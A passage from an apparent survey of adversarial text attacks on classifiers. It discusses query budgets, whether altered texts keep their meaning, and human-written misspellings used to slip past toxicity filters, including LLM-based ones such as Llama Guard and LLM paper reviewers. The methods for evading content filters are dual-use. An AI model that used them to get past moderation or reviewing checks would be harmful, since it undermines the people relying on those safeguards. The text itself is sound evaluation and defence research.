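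Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. They argue that no single limit suits every case, since some services allow very few submissions in a given period and others many more. BODEGA therefore sets no limit but records the number of queries per text. These are averages over an LSTM, BERT and two versions of Gemma, a language model from Google:

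| Attack | Queries per news article | Labels changed | Queries per sentence | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 391 | 33% | 27 | 26% |
| TextFooler | 793 | 77% | 62 | 72% |
| PWWS | 2,052 | 79% | 132 | 74% |
| Genetic | 1,741 | 81% | 887 | 84% |
| BAE | 589 | 60% | 33 | 21% |
| BERT-Attack | 910 | 90% | 76 | 72% |

The classifiers had to recognise politically biased articles in the first test and sentences containing propaganda in the second. Most of the attacks needed more than ten times as many queries for an article as for a sentence, because articles have more words to rank and replace. The success rates count any change of label, including a change from wrong to right.

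To compare attacks, Przybyła and colleagues multiply three numbers for each text: 1 if the label changed or 0 if it didn't, a score for similar meaning, and a score for similar spelling. They call the average over all texts the BODEGA score. On the propaganda sentences, the genetic attack scored highest at 0.49, just ahead of BERT-Attack at 0.46, but it used nearly 12 times as many queries. An attacker who pays for each query or risks being blocked would probably choose BERT-Attack.

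An evolutionary attack from June 2026 involves a similar trade-off. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, compared their attack, GAversary, with BAE and A2T. These are the results for a BERT classifier of film-review sentences:

| Attack | Access | Accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
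| No attack | – | 84.2% | – | – |
| A2T | gradients | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | scores | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | scores | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

On AG's News, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2% with 218 queries, while BAE lowered it to 81.6% with 123. Across all the tests, GAversary used 1.5 to 2.1 times as many queries as BAE and about six to eight times as many as A2T. It also changed more words and had no limits on sentence similarity or part of speech, so the extra queries explain only part of its success.

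The reported query counts are doubtful because some queries may be missing from them. According to the paper's table of settings, GAversary starts with 20 altered texts, and the method applies five replacements to each. For every replacement, the attacker picks the candidate that moves the model's prediction furthest. Comparing just two candidates each time would take 200 queries before the first round, which is more than the average reported for any of the three film-review classifiers.

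GAversary's candidates look like neighbours of the original word, as in a synonym attack. It replaces "powerful" with "emphatic" and "unclear" with "nebulous", and the surrounding words alone would hardly suggest either replacement. Singh and colleagues, however, say that the attack hides the word to be replaced and generates candidates from the words around it, which would make it a contextual attack.

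### What an outsider can find out

Guo and colleagues write that most real-world services return no confidence scores, but they give no count. Someone who posts on a social network usually sees, at best, whether the post stays up. If they are right, the many published attacks that use scores assume access that outsiders usually don't have.

Przybyła and colleagues think both extremes are unrealistic for a content filter. Its owner rarely publishes the model and probably updates it often, so outsiders are unlikely to have gradients. But they may know something about the model, because developers tend to reuse the same few pretrained ones. BODEGA also gives the attacker the scores and the training data, which is probably more than an outsider would have.

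An outsider who has the training data can train a substitute classifier and query it without limit. The substitute also provides scores and gradients, and the attacker sends only the finished text to the real classifier. Query limits therefore offer little protection, although a text that fools the substitute may not fool the real classifier.

When an attacker uses a contextual attack such as BERT-Attack on a classifier built from BERT, the attacker's language model and the victim model started from the same pretraining. They probably split text in the same way and represent many words similarly, so the attacker may be able to learn something about the victim from their own model. This is still much less than gradient access, because the attacker lacks the parameters that the owner changed when turning BERT into a classifier.

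It's unclear how much this helps. If it helped a lot, classifiers built from BERT should be unusually vulnerable to BERT-Attack. In BODEGA's fact-checking test, where BERT-Attack had the highest average score, the best attack on BERT scored 0.53, and the best attacks on the two Gemma models scored 0.57 and 0.58. That is weak evidence against a large advantage, since the models differ in many other ways. A better test would attack the same classifier twice, once with proposals from the model it was built on and once with proposals from an unrelated model.

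### What an owner can use

Chen and colleagues point out that evaluators who own the victim model usually have full access to it, including its parameters and gradients, and can use that access for a stricter test. Singh and colleagues add that extra queries matter less in offline tests.

For an owner, running time may matter more than the number of queries. On BERT, GAversary took 1,547 seconds and BAE took 1,484, although GAversary used twice as many queries. On a small convolutional network, GAversary took 66 seconds and BAE took 666. BAE probably spent most of that time running its own language model and checking sentence similarity.

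An owner who wants to find as many of a model's errors as possible should test with every level of access, even if the only likely attackers are outsiders. To estimate how often outsiders would succeed, the owner needs a separate test in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels and has a realistic query limit. An evaluator who rents a model from another company may only be able to run the second test.

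## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack counts as a success when the victim model changes its answer, but the new answer is an error only if the original label is still correct. Researchers check whether the altered text has the same correct label, whether it has the same meaning, and whether a reader would notice the alteration.

A text can pass one of these tests and fail another. Changing "a warm and funny film" to "a warm and touching film" keeps the positive label but not the meaning. Changing it to "a slow and boring film" would escape notice but change both the label and the meaning. More rarely, a change keeps the meaning but alters the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when a classifier sorts passages into modern and early modern English.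 In another of the paper's examples, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which few reviewers would write.

Chen and colleagues define validity more strictly. The altered text must keep its label, and the part that determines the label must keep its meaning. In a film review, that part would include "funny" but probably not the name of the cinema.

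### Why successful attacks favour changed meanings

An attacker keeps the replacements that change the victim model's label. If the model is accurate, the replacements most likely to do this are those that change the opinion or topic of the text. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an attack on a filter for toxic comments. The attack changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" in a complaint about the government of Seattle, and the filter changed its label from toxic to benign. The attack software recorded this as a success, although the new label was correct.

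This selection effect can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the candidate replacements reverse a review's opinion, and the classifier changes its label for 90% of these. Suppose it also wrongly changes its label for 5% of the replacements that keep the opinion. Then it changes its label correctly for 9% of all candidates and wrongly for 4.5%. Two thirds of the attack's "successes" are invalid because the replacement reversed the opinion, although only a tenth of all candidates did. If a better classifier wrongly changes its label for only 1% of the replacements that keep the opinion, the invalid share rises to 91%, so a high share of invalid successes can be a sign of a good classifier.

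In 2021, Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks on BERT and checked which label each original and replacement word was most strongly associated with in the training data. On Yelp reviews, which have two labels, 73% to 76% of the original words were most strongly associated with the correct label, depending on the attack, compared with only 34% to 45% of the replacements. On AG's News, which has four labels, the share fell from 53–67% to 9–25%. These figures suggest that the attacks changed the meaning of the text, but don't prove it, because a word typical of another label can still be a fair synonym.

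They also found that three of the four attacks tend to insert rare words. On Yelp, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 4,240 times in the training data, and the median replacement only 19 times. If a rare word is a good synonym and causes a misclassification, the error is real. BERT-Attack was the exception, with medians of 4,521 and 3,398, so its successes probably depend less on unfamiliar words.

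### How people rate the replacements

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning. They wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as "can't compares".

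The team then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9 and between the sentences to 0.98, and they added the grammar checker. These are the results against BERT in 2020:

| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success rate, original limits | Success rate, strict limits |
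|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

A more thorough search hardly helped. On the film-review sentences, the genetic algorithm with the same strict limits succeeded 12.0% of the time and used an average of 4,432 queries, compared with 27 for the greedy search. The attacks mostly failed because they had few acceptable replacements left to try.

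Much of TextFooler's success depends on comparing each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. When Hauser and colleagues compared each version with the original and kept the same thresholds, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With a minimum word similarity of 0.8 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9, the rates fell further, to 7.5% on AG's News and 11.1% on Yelp.

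The low rates are only an approximate measure of how often valid synonyms fool BERT. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accept some replacements that fall below the limits Morris and colleagues chose, so strict limits discard some valid attacks. Raters may also have rejected some individual texts even though the average rating was 4.

For their own human study, Hauser and colleagues collected 100 replacements from each attack and showed each pair of words to ten crowd workers without any context. They showed another 100 per attack to five workers each, this time inside a fragment of 11 words. The workers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. The last two columns give the share of replacements with an average above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree":

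| Attack | Success, AG's News | Success, Yelp | Meaning kept, words alone | Meaning kept, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 0% | 3% |

PWWS did about as well as TextFooler on isolated words but much worse in context, as we would expect if WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE had the lowest success rate and the worst replacements, so a low success rate does not guarantee that an attack's successes are valid.

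Both teams say that the wording of the question matters. Raters asked whether two long texts are "similar" may well say yes because only a few words differ. Even when Hauser and colleagues asked a more precise question in a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The team added an example to the instructions and rejected workers who failed on test pairs like this one.

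### From single replacements to whole texts

Most attacked texts contain several replacements, and one bad replacement can spoil a text. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words and $q$ is the share of valid replacements. For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24. A text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is $0.24^3$, or about 1.4%.

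Averaged over the actual numbers of changed words, the estimated share of successful attacks that preserve meaning is around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore claim that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Texts with three or more changed words can contribute at most 1.4 percentage points to TextFooler's 4%, so most of its attacks that preserve meaning must have changed only one or two words.

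The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They think the true share of valid attacks is even lower, partly because all the attacks except PWWS choose a mild replacement once the label is about to flip, so the last change tends to be better than the earlier ones. If the three replacements in a text had a 12%, 12% and 48% chance of being valid, the average would still be 24%, but the chance that all three are valid would be 0.7% instead of 1.4%. They also expect readers to be less tolerant of several changes together, even when each would be acceptable alone.

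Differences between texts have the opposite effect. Some texts have more words with close synonyms than others. Suppose replacements are valid 44% of the time in half the texts and 4% of the time in the other half. The average is again 24%, but now about 4.3% of texts with three changes are valid, three times the original estimate. Hauser and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and we can't tell from the ratings of separate fragments which effect is larger.

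The sample size adds further uncertainty. With 100 rated replacements, the true value of $q$ could plausibly be from about 17% to 33%, which would put the figure for three changes between 0.5% and 3.6%.

The exact estimate of 96% to 99% is therefore fragile, but the main conclusion holds. Even in the extreme case, where the replacements in each text are either all valid or all invalid, about 76% of TextFooler's successes would fail this test of meaning.

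### Labels survive more often than meanings

Readers may still recognise a negative review when several of its words are wrong. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with 378 participants, compared with ten in the study by Morris and colleagues. They ran nine attacks from TextAttack on sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and kept only the altered texts that changed the classifier's prediction. The texts had at most 50 words. Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered texts one at a time, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, participants compared altered texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

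| Text | Source of replacements | Correct label | Meaning rating | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | word vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Fast genetic attack | word vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
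| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |

Participants labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. On BAE's and CLARE's texts, they did little better than random guessing. With about 210 judgements per attack, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but the gap between TextFooler and PWWS is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

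These results are much more favourable to TextFooler than those of Hauser and colleagues, but both studies rank TextFooler first, followed by PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. The results differ because a replacement can fail to preserve a word's meaning without affecting the label. A reader may disagree that "gargantuan" means "great" but still recognise "gargantuan character interaction" as praise.

Guessing also raises the scores in a task with two labels. If readers guessed at random when they could not tell the label, the 63.5% for particle swarm would mean that they recognised the label in only 27% of its texts. The same calculation gives about 72% for TextFooler and 78% for the originals.

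The source of the synonyms seems to matter as much as the type of attack. TextFooler and the fast genetic attack, which use word vectors, preserved meaning better than PWWS, which uses WordNet, and particle swarm, which uses HowNet. But the comparison doesn't isolate the source, because the attacks also have different constraints. TextFooler restricts part of speech and sentence similarity, while PWWS does not. The fast genetic attack can change at most 20% of the words in a text, while other attacks changed as many as 40% in some texts.

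Chen and colleagues applied their stricter definition to typo, synonym and contextual attacks in 2023. Three annotators compared each altered text with the original and voted on whether it kept both the label and the relevant meaning. A text that was hard to understand counted as invalid. The team rated 50 successful attacks of each kind at each perturbation degree, with these shares valid:

| Share changed | Light typos | Heavy typos | Synonyms | Contextual |
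|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 96% | 44% | 46% |
| 10% | 100% | 94% | 32% | 44% |
| 30% | 100% | 26% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 82% | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 80% | 64% | 2% | 14% | 6% |

The percentages for light typos, synonyms and contextual replacements refer to words, while those for heavy typos refer to characters. Light typos are also limited to one edit per word. In the earlier sentence of nine words and 51 characters, a rate of 30% would mean about three edits for light typos and about 15 for heavy typos. The sharp fall in the column for heavy typos therefore doesn't show that moderate misspelling destroys meaning.

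This column helps interpret RoBERTa-base's earlier worst-case scores, which come from the same kind of typos. With typos in 5% or 10% of the characters, nearly all successful attacks were valid, so most of the model's failures were real errors. At 30%, only about a quarter were valid, so the worst-case score of 0.4% greatly understates the model's robustness.

The synonym figures apply to replacements from WordNet and HowNet, which also did worst among the synonym attacks in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The 44% may not hold for an attack that uses word vectors and strict limits. With only 50 texts per figure, the difference between 44% for synonyms and 46% for contextual replacements is negligible. Other evidence, including the 7% that Fazla and colleagues found, is less favourable to contextual attacks.

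Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relation between the number of changed words and whether participants chose the correct label, which seems to contradict the falling percentages in the table. But they did find that more changes did more damage to the meaning. Since Chen and colleagues require both the label and the meaning to be preserved, their figures would fall even if only the meaning changed. The annotators also rated only successful attacks, while the average scores of Chen and colleagues include versions that the model classified correctly. Because of the selection effect, a larger share of these correctly classified versions is probably valid.

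### Whether readers notice

Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected 60.3% of the altered texts of having been changed, compared with 21.4% of the originals. In the texts they suspected, they picked out 45% of the altered words. In a separate task, where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52%.

Morris and colleagues obtained a similar result with TextFooler in 2020. Their judges told altered film-review sentences from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The later study's suspicion rates for TextFooler correspond to 70% accuracy if half the texts were altered. In Morris's study, the judges' accuracy fell to 58.8% with the stricter limits, so replacements that preserve meaning are also harder to spot.

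Contextual attacks can hide a change of meaning better than synonym attacks. Participants suspected BAE's texts less often than TextFooler's, although they could barely identify the correct labels of BAE's texts. The words BERT proposes usually fit the sentence, and a reader who can't see the original has no reason to suspect a fluent sentence that expresses the wrong opinion.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious. They report that participants suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. These two labels may be swapped, in which case errors do arouse suspicion. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so a "yes" means no errors. The figures for individual attacks are further evidence of a swap. BERT-Attack has the lowest reported rate of errors when readers saw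 its texts alone, at 23.7%, but the highest rate of added errors when they also saw the originals, at 55.4%. CLARE has the highest rate in the first case and the lowest in the second.

Changes are probably much easier to miss in a long document. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and other language models that review scientific papers. They used attacks including DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and altered only passages that overlapped with the model's own review of the paper. They asked participants in a user study to identify the attacked papers and locate the altered paragraphs, and concluded that people don't notice the changes. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because a few odd words are less conspicuous in a scientific paper than in a 50-word review.

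The attacks raised the models' scores for 71% to 92% of the papers, but a rise of one point in the total of eight scores counted as a success. The attacker also kept the best result from roughly 25 to 70 queries. If a model's scores vary from one run to the next, the highest of 50 would often beat the first by a point without any attack. The success rates may therefore be partly due to random variation.

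### Why one filter does not suit every attack

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most attack software relies on automatic filters. The usual filter measures the similarity between the vectors of the original and altered sentences. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) tested whether this filter can separate valid from invalid replacements. As more words were replaced, similarity fell in nearly the same way for antonyms as for synonyms, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. A common threshold of around 0.85 therefore lets many antonyms through.

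This is probably because changing one word barely changes the vector of a whole sentence, and because people use antonyms in similar contexts. For example, in tests by Hauser and colleagues, BAE's sentence threshold was far stricter than BERT-Attack's, but raters accepted even fewer of BAE's replacements. The filter blocked many attacks without improving the ones that remained.

Hauser and colleagues found that ratings rose with sentence similarity across all four attacks. But ratings also rose with the similarity of the two words, and they analysed each measure separately, so part of the sentence filter's apparent benefit may come from word similarity. Morris and colleagues provide better evidence of what each filter contributes. On the film-review sentences, their strict attack succeeded 10.6% of the time. The rate was 11.6% without the grammar checker, 28.7% without the sentence filter,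 and 52.9% without the word filter.

The word filter works for synonyms because counter-fitting has pushed antonyms apart in the vector table. It is useless for most typos because the table is unlikely to contain words like "fnny". An evaluator who rejects every word missing from the table would reject nearly all misspellings, including those any reader can correct.

Fluency filters have a similar problem. They usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Misspellings such as "chancs" and "takke" raise perplexity, so Chen and colleagues warn that a filter may remove a sentence that contains them, although its meaning is clear and real users write this way. "The film was terrible" passes because it is fluent, even when it replaces "The film was wonderful" and reverses the meaning. These filters favor contextual attacks, which choose words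 that a language model rates as probable.

Chen and colleagues compared filters based on sentence similarity, grammar and perplexity with perturbation degree, a simple measure of how much text had changed. They sorted altered texts into five levels of predicted validity and checked the levels against human ratings. The three filters gave inconsistent results, while validity rose more steadily as perturbation degree fell.

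No single limit on perturbation degree suits all attacks. In the human ratings reported by Chen and colleagues, light typos in half of the words left 82% of the texts valid, while synonyms in 5% of the words left only 44% valid. A limit strict enough for synonyms would needlessly exclude most typo tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that future evaluations could account for these differences by using the human ratings as weights when combining scores from different perturbation degrees.

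### Filtering with language models

TaeBench is a large attempt to automate such checks. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 versions of attacks on filters for toxic comments, with typos, synonyms and contextual replacements, and produced 936,742 altered texts. They removed duplicates, then texts with grammar errors, and then texts that a classifier judged unnatural. In the last step, a text had to count as toxic according to both Mistral-7B, a language model with written instructions and five examples, and a version of RoBERTa trained on human labels. People checked 200 texts from each stage:

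| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar errors removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic texts removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The pipeline kept only 28% of the texts, but most of those it discarded were duplicates or apparently valid. Based on the human ratings, about 353,000 texts were toxic before the last step and 249,000 after it, so that step would have discarded about 104,000 toxic texts to remove 33,000 harmless ones. These numbers are imprecise because they are based on samples of 200, but the last step probably discarded more valid texts than invalid ones.

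The starting figure of 88.5% is far higher than the validity Chen and colleagues found for synonyms. Zhu and colleagues checked only whether the label still applied, and a comment can still be toxic after losing one insult. Many of their attacks also changed less than 10% of the words, and their collection includes typos.

As an automatic judge, Mistral-7B was right only 76% of the time. A newer model would probably do better, but any language model that checks for toxicity may be misled by the same replacement as the victim model. The pipeline then discards the text as harmless, although texts that mislead several models are among the most useful for an evaluator. People would have to check a sample of the rejected texts to find out how often this happens.

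The extra checks made little difference when the texts were used to train a more robust filter. A DistilBERT classifier missed 75.0% of toxic test texts originally, 14.6% after TaeBench was added to its training data, and 16.6% after the same number of unchecked texts was added instead. With another filter, Detoxify, the unchecked texts gave a slightly better result than the checked ones.

The remaining errors affect robustness measurements most when a model does well. In 2024, Llama Guard, a content filter from Meta, missed 77.2% of TaeBench's altered comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. People would call roughly 6% of the collection harmless. Even if Llama Guard was right about all of those, it still missed most of the toxic texts, though it may have missed some of them before the alteration too. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that Zhu and colleagues ran with GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed only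 8.9%, and as many as two thirds of those apparent errors could be correct answers.

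## Which real inputs each kind of attack resembles

Testing a classifier on altered text helps predict how well it will work in practice only if people send it similar text. Chen and colleagues chose their attacks with this in mind and labelled each one by who mainly writes such text. Typos have both the ordinary-user and malicious-user labels, because both groups misspell words. Synonym and contextual replacements have only the ordinary-user label.

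Chen and colleagues argue for these labels but don't compare their altered texts with real messages. Other researchers have collected misspellings from the web or asked people to replace words, and their findings support some of the labels better than others.

### Accidental typos

Everyone mistypes words, so the ordinary-user label for typos is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that random edits resemble the slips people make. On a standard English keyboard, "s" has six neighbouring letters and "w", "e" and "t" have four each, so there are 22 ways to hit one neighbouring key by mistake when typing "sweet". A program that replaces one letter at random can produce 125 different strings, so only about 18% of its edits would imitate this kind of slip. MulTypo avoids the problem by using only neighbouring keys for replacements.

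Chen and colleagues limit ordinary users to one edit per word. This rules out the most garbled words, but the program can still choose any letter.

The share of misspelled words matters too. Chen and colleagues test levels from 5% to 60% without relating them to how often people misspell words. The lowest level, one word in 20, seems plausible for a hurried comment. People seem unlikely to misspell more than half their words by accident, so results at the highest levels are probably a poor guide to how classifiers handle ordinary users' text.

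### Misspellings collected from the web

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected misspellings instead of generating them. They searched more than 18 million texts from nine datasets, including Reddit posts, tweets, Wikipedia discussions, news comments and search queries. They chose datasets with a lot of offensive text because they expected people to alter words there. The resulting collection, ANTHRO, contains over 600,000 variants of English words, counting different capitalisations separately.

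Le and colleagues matched variants to words by giving every string a code for its sound. The code keeps the first letters, drops the later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630. A string counts as a variant of a word if they share a code and the edit distance between them is small.

Because the matching is automatic, it also picks up unrelated words. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) point out in *NoisyHate* that it treats "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other. It also doesn't separate accidental changes from deliberate ones, so ANTHRO doesn't show how many of the 600,000 variants come from people trying to get past a filter.

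The collected variants are more diverse than the output of typo attacks. People repeat letters, add hyphens, spell words by sound and capitalise part of a word to highlight a second word inside it, as in "democRATs". Many of these changes take several edits, and some depend on a joke that a program would be unlikely to find.

Le and colleagues generated every variant that each attack allows for a list of offensive words, then searched for these variants in real comments. For news sites, they used more than 3,000 words and 34 million comments. For Reddit, they used five common swear words and counted a variant only if at least 50 people had written it. VIPER, one of the attacks, replaces letters with similar-looking characters.

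| Attack | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 1 of 31 | 25 of about 19,000 (0.1%) |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 | 51 of about 19,000 (0.3%) |
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (52%) | about 11,000 of 152,000 (7%) |
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82%) | about 16,000 of 29,000 (56%) |

People had typed all of ANTHRO's variants somewhere, but only 56% appeared in the news comments, so a variant's absence from those 34 million comments is weak evidence that nobody would write it. Only 7% of TextBugger's variants appeared there, but TextBugger generates five times as many variants as ANTHRO. It produced about 11,000 spellings that commenters had used, compared with ANTHRO's 16,000. A test based on TextBugger would also include about 141,000 spellings that none of the commenters had used.

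The DeepWordBug figures probably don't apply to the attack as Gao and colleagues published it. Single-letter edits turn "sweet" alone into 283 strings, but the version in this test produced only 31 variants of five words. Le and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as using look-alike characters, so their software apparently covered only a small part of the original.

Raters also compared pairs of altered comments, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and chose the one a person was more likely to have written. They preferred ANTHRO's. Some explained that "stuupid" looked like a genuine typo and "sutpid" did not. But "sutpid" swaps two letters typed with different hands, as MulTypo does to imitate real typing. The raters may have been judging which spellings they had seen online, where deliberate misspellings are common, rather than which errors people make by accident.

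### What classifiers did with human misspellings

In 2022, Le and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. When the defender first converted accented and look-alike characters to plain letters, TextBugger and ANTHRO, which uses spellings that people had written, both succeeded on about 81% of texts. Adding a spelling corrector reduced TextBugger's success rate to 66% and ANTHRO's to 74%, so the corrector helped about half as much against the human-written spellings.

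The success rates in the paper's abstract, around 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, are for a combined attack that can also use TextBugger's misspellings. With the same defences in place, ANTHRO alone succeeded on 63% of texts against BERT and 84% against RoBERTa.

All of these attacks search for the most damaging variant of each word. Le and colleagues also tested human variants without this search, by replacing random words and sending the texts to Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. What they call the service's precision fell from 0.95 on unaltered text to 0.82 when half of each text was altered, and to 0.12 under the combined attack. All 200 texts were toxic, so this figure is presumably the share that the service recognised as toxic. Human misspellings seem to do much more harm when an attacker chooses them than when they occur at random.

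Le and colleagues reduced ANTHRO's success rate on the three tasks from 71–82% to 30–41% by training BERT on human misspellings from a separate set of news comments.

Ye and colleagues built the NoisyHate test set from ANTHRO's variants and a public collection of about 2 million comments. They used a BERT classifier to find the word that most affected each comment's toxicity score, then replaced it with a human-written variant. Crowd workers checked whether the variant suited the sentence. Ye and colleagues removed the sentences where workers had failed to locate the altered word, which left 1,707 of the 2,120 altered sentences. The workers approved 1,339 of these.

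The spellings in NoisyHate come from people, but a program determined where they appear. During cleaning, Ye and colleagues also removed comments with non-standard English words, probably including many with their writers' own misspellings. They sampled rarer kinds of variant more often to make the set more diverse, so it doesn't show how common each kind is.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective API recognised 81.4% of the original sentences as toxic and 67.2% of the altered ones, the highest rate on the altered set. RoBERTa had the highest rate on the originals, at 91.5%. BERT was second on the altered sentences with 55.7%, so changing a single word in each sentence must have lowered RoBERTa's rate by at least 35 percentage points. BERT's result may be slightly too low because another BERT classifier was used to choose which words to alter.

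These results may already be out of date, because filter owners can respond to known misspellings. Ye and colleagues list four altered comments from papers published between 2017 and 2019. Perspective API originally gave them toxicity scores between 0.07 and 0.27, but in 2022 it scored them between 0.55 and 0.88. Both studies also predate the general-purpose models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2025, using simulated slips instead of spellings collected from users.

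### Synonyms and differences between writers

Two people describing the same film may choose different words, such as "funny" and "amusing", and a classifier should handle both. This is a good reason to give synonym replacements the ordinary-user label, but many of the texts that synonym attacks produce look nothing like this natural variation in wording.

Morris and colleagues found that unusual grammar errors like "want to knew" occurred twice in 3,115 texts before the attacks and 123 times after them. This is one sign that the attacks' substitutions differ from ordinary variation in word choice, since someone who prefers a different word still usually puts it in the right form.

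Attacks may also choose different kinds of words from those people choose. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowd workers to replace words in IMDB film reviews until a RoBERTa classifier mislabelled them. The workers had to preserve the sentiment and grammar and could not add or delete words. After each attempt they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed, and the interface highlighted the words that mattered most to its decision.

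The team ran four attacks on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the results. In the table, the last column multiplies the first two figures to estimate how often each method changed the classifier's label without changing the sentiment:

| Source of replacements | Classifier's label changed | Sentiment kept, among these | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic attack (word vectors) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
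| BAE (language model) | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Particle swarm (HowNet) | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler (word vectors) | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

People preserved the sentiment less often than any of the programs, although the instructions told them to preserve it. When their attempts failed to change the label, they preserved the sentiment 90% of the time. As with automated attacks, replacements that fooled the classifier were more likely to have changed the review's sentiment. The programs have an advantage over people because their word lists and filters remove many of the worst candidates in advance.

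Sentiment is also easier to preserve in a full review than in a short text, because the rest of the review still shows what the writer thought. This probably explains much of the difference between BAE's 82% here and the 55.4% of its short texts that readers labelled correctly in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study.

In most comparisons, Mozes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in naturalness between the human and machine versions. With three or four ratings per text, they could easily have missed a small difference. The human versions contained fewer new grammar errors than the versions produced by most attacks.

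This is weak support for the ordinary-user label. The participants were trying to fool a classifier and could see which words to replace, so their choices don't show how two reviewers would naturally differ. Chen and colleagues themselves exclude examples that people have written to fool a model, because they can't clearly say what kind of real input these represent. A more direct test would collect several people's descriptions of the same film and compare their wording with an attack's output.

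The study does show that someone can use synonyms maliciously without any attack software. The participants who succeeded needed only 10.9 queries on average, while some of the programs needed thousands. But participants took an average of 111 minutes for four reviews, or about 28 minutes each, which would discourage anyone who wanted to post hundreds of messages.

### Synonyms as a disguise

People may also replace words to hide that a machine wrote a text. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with WordNet. Its system marks text while a language model writes it, so that a detector can later label the text as written by a person, edited by AI or written by AI. Each of the two AI roles is assigned a random half of the model's vocabulary, and the model favours tokens from the half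 that matches its role. The detector counts the tokens from each half.

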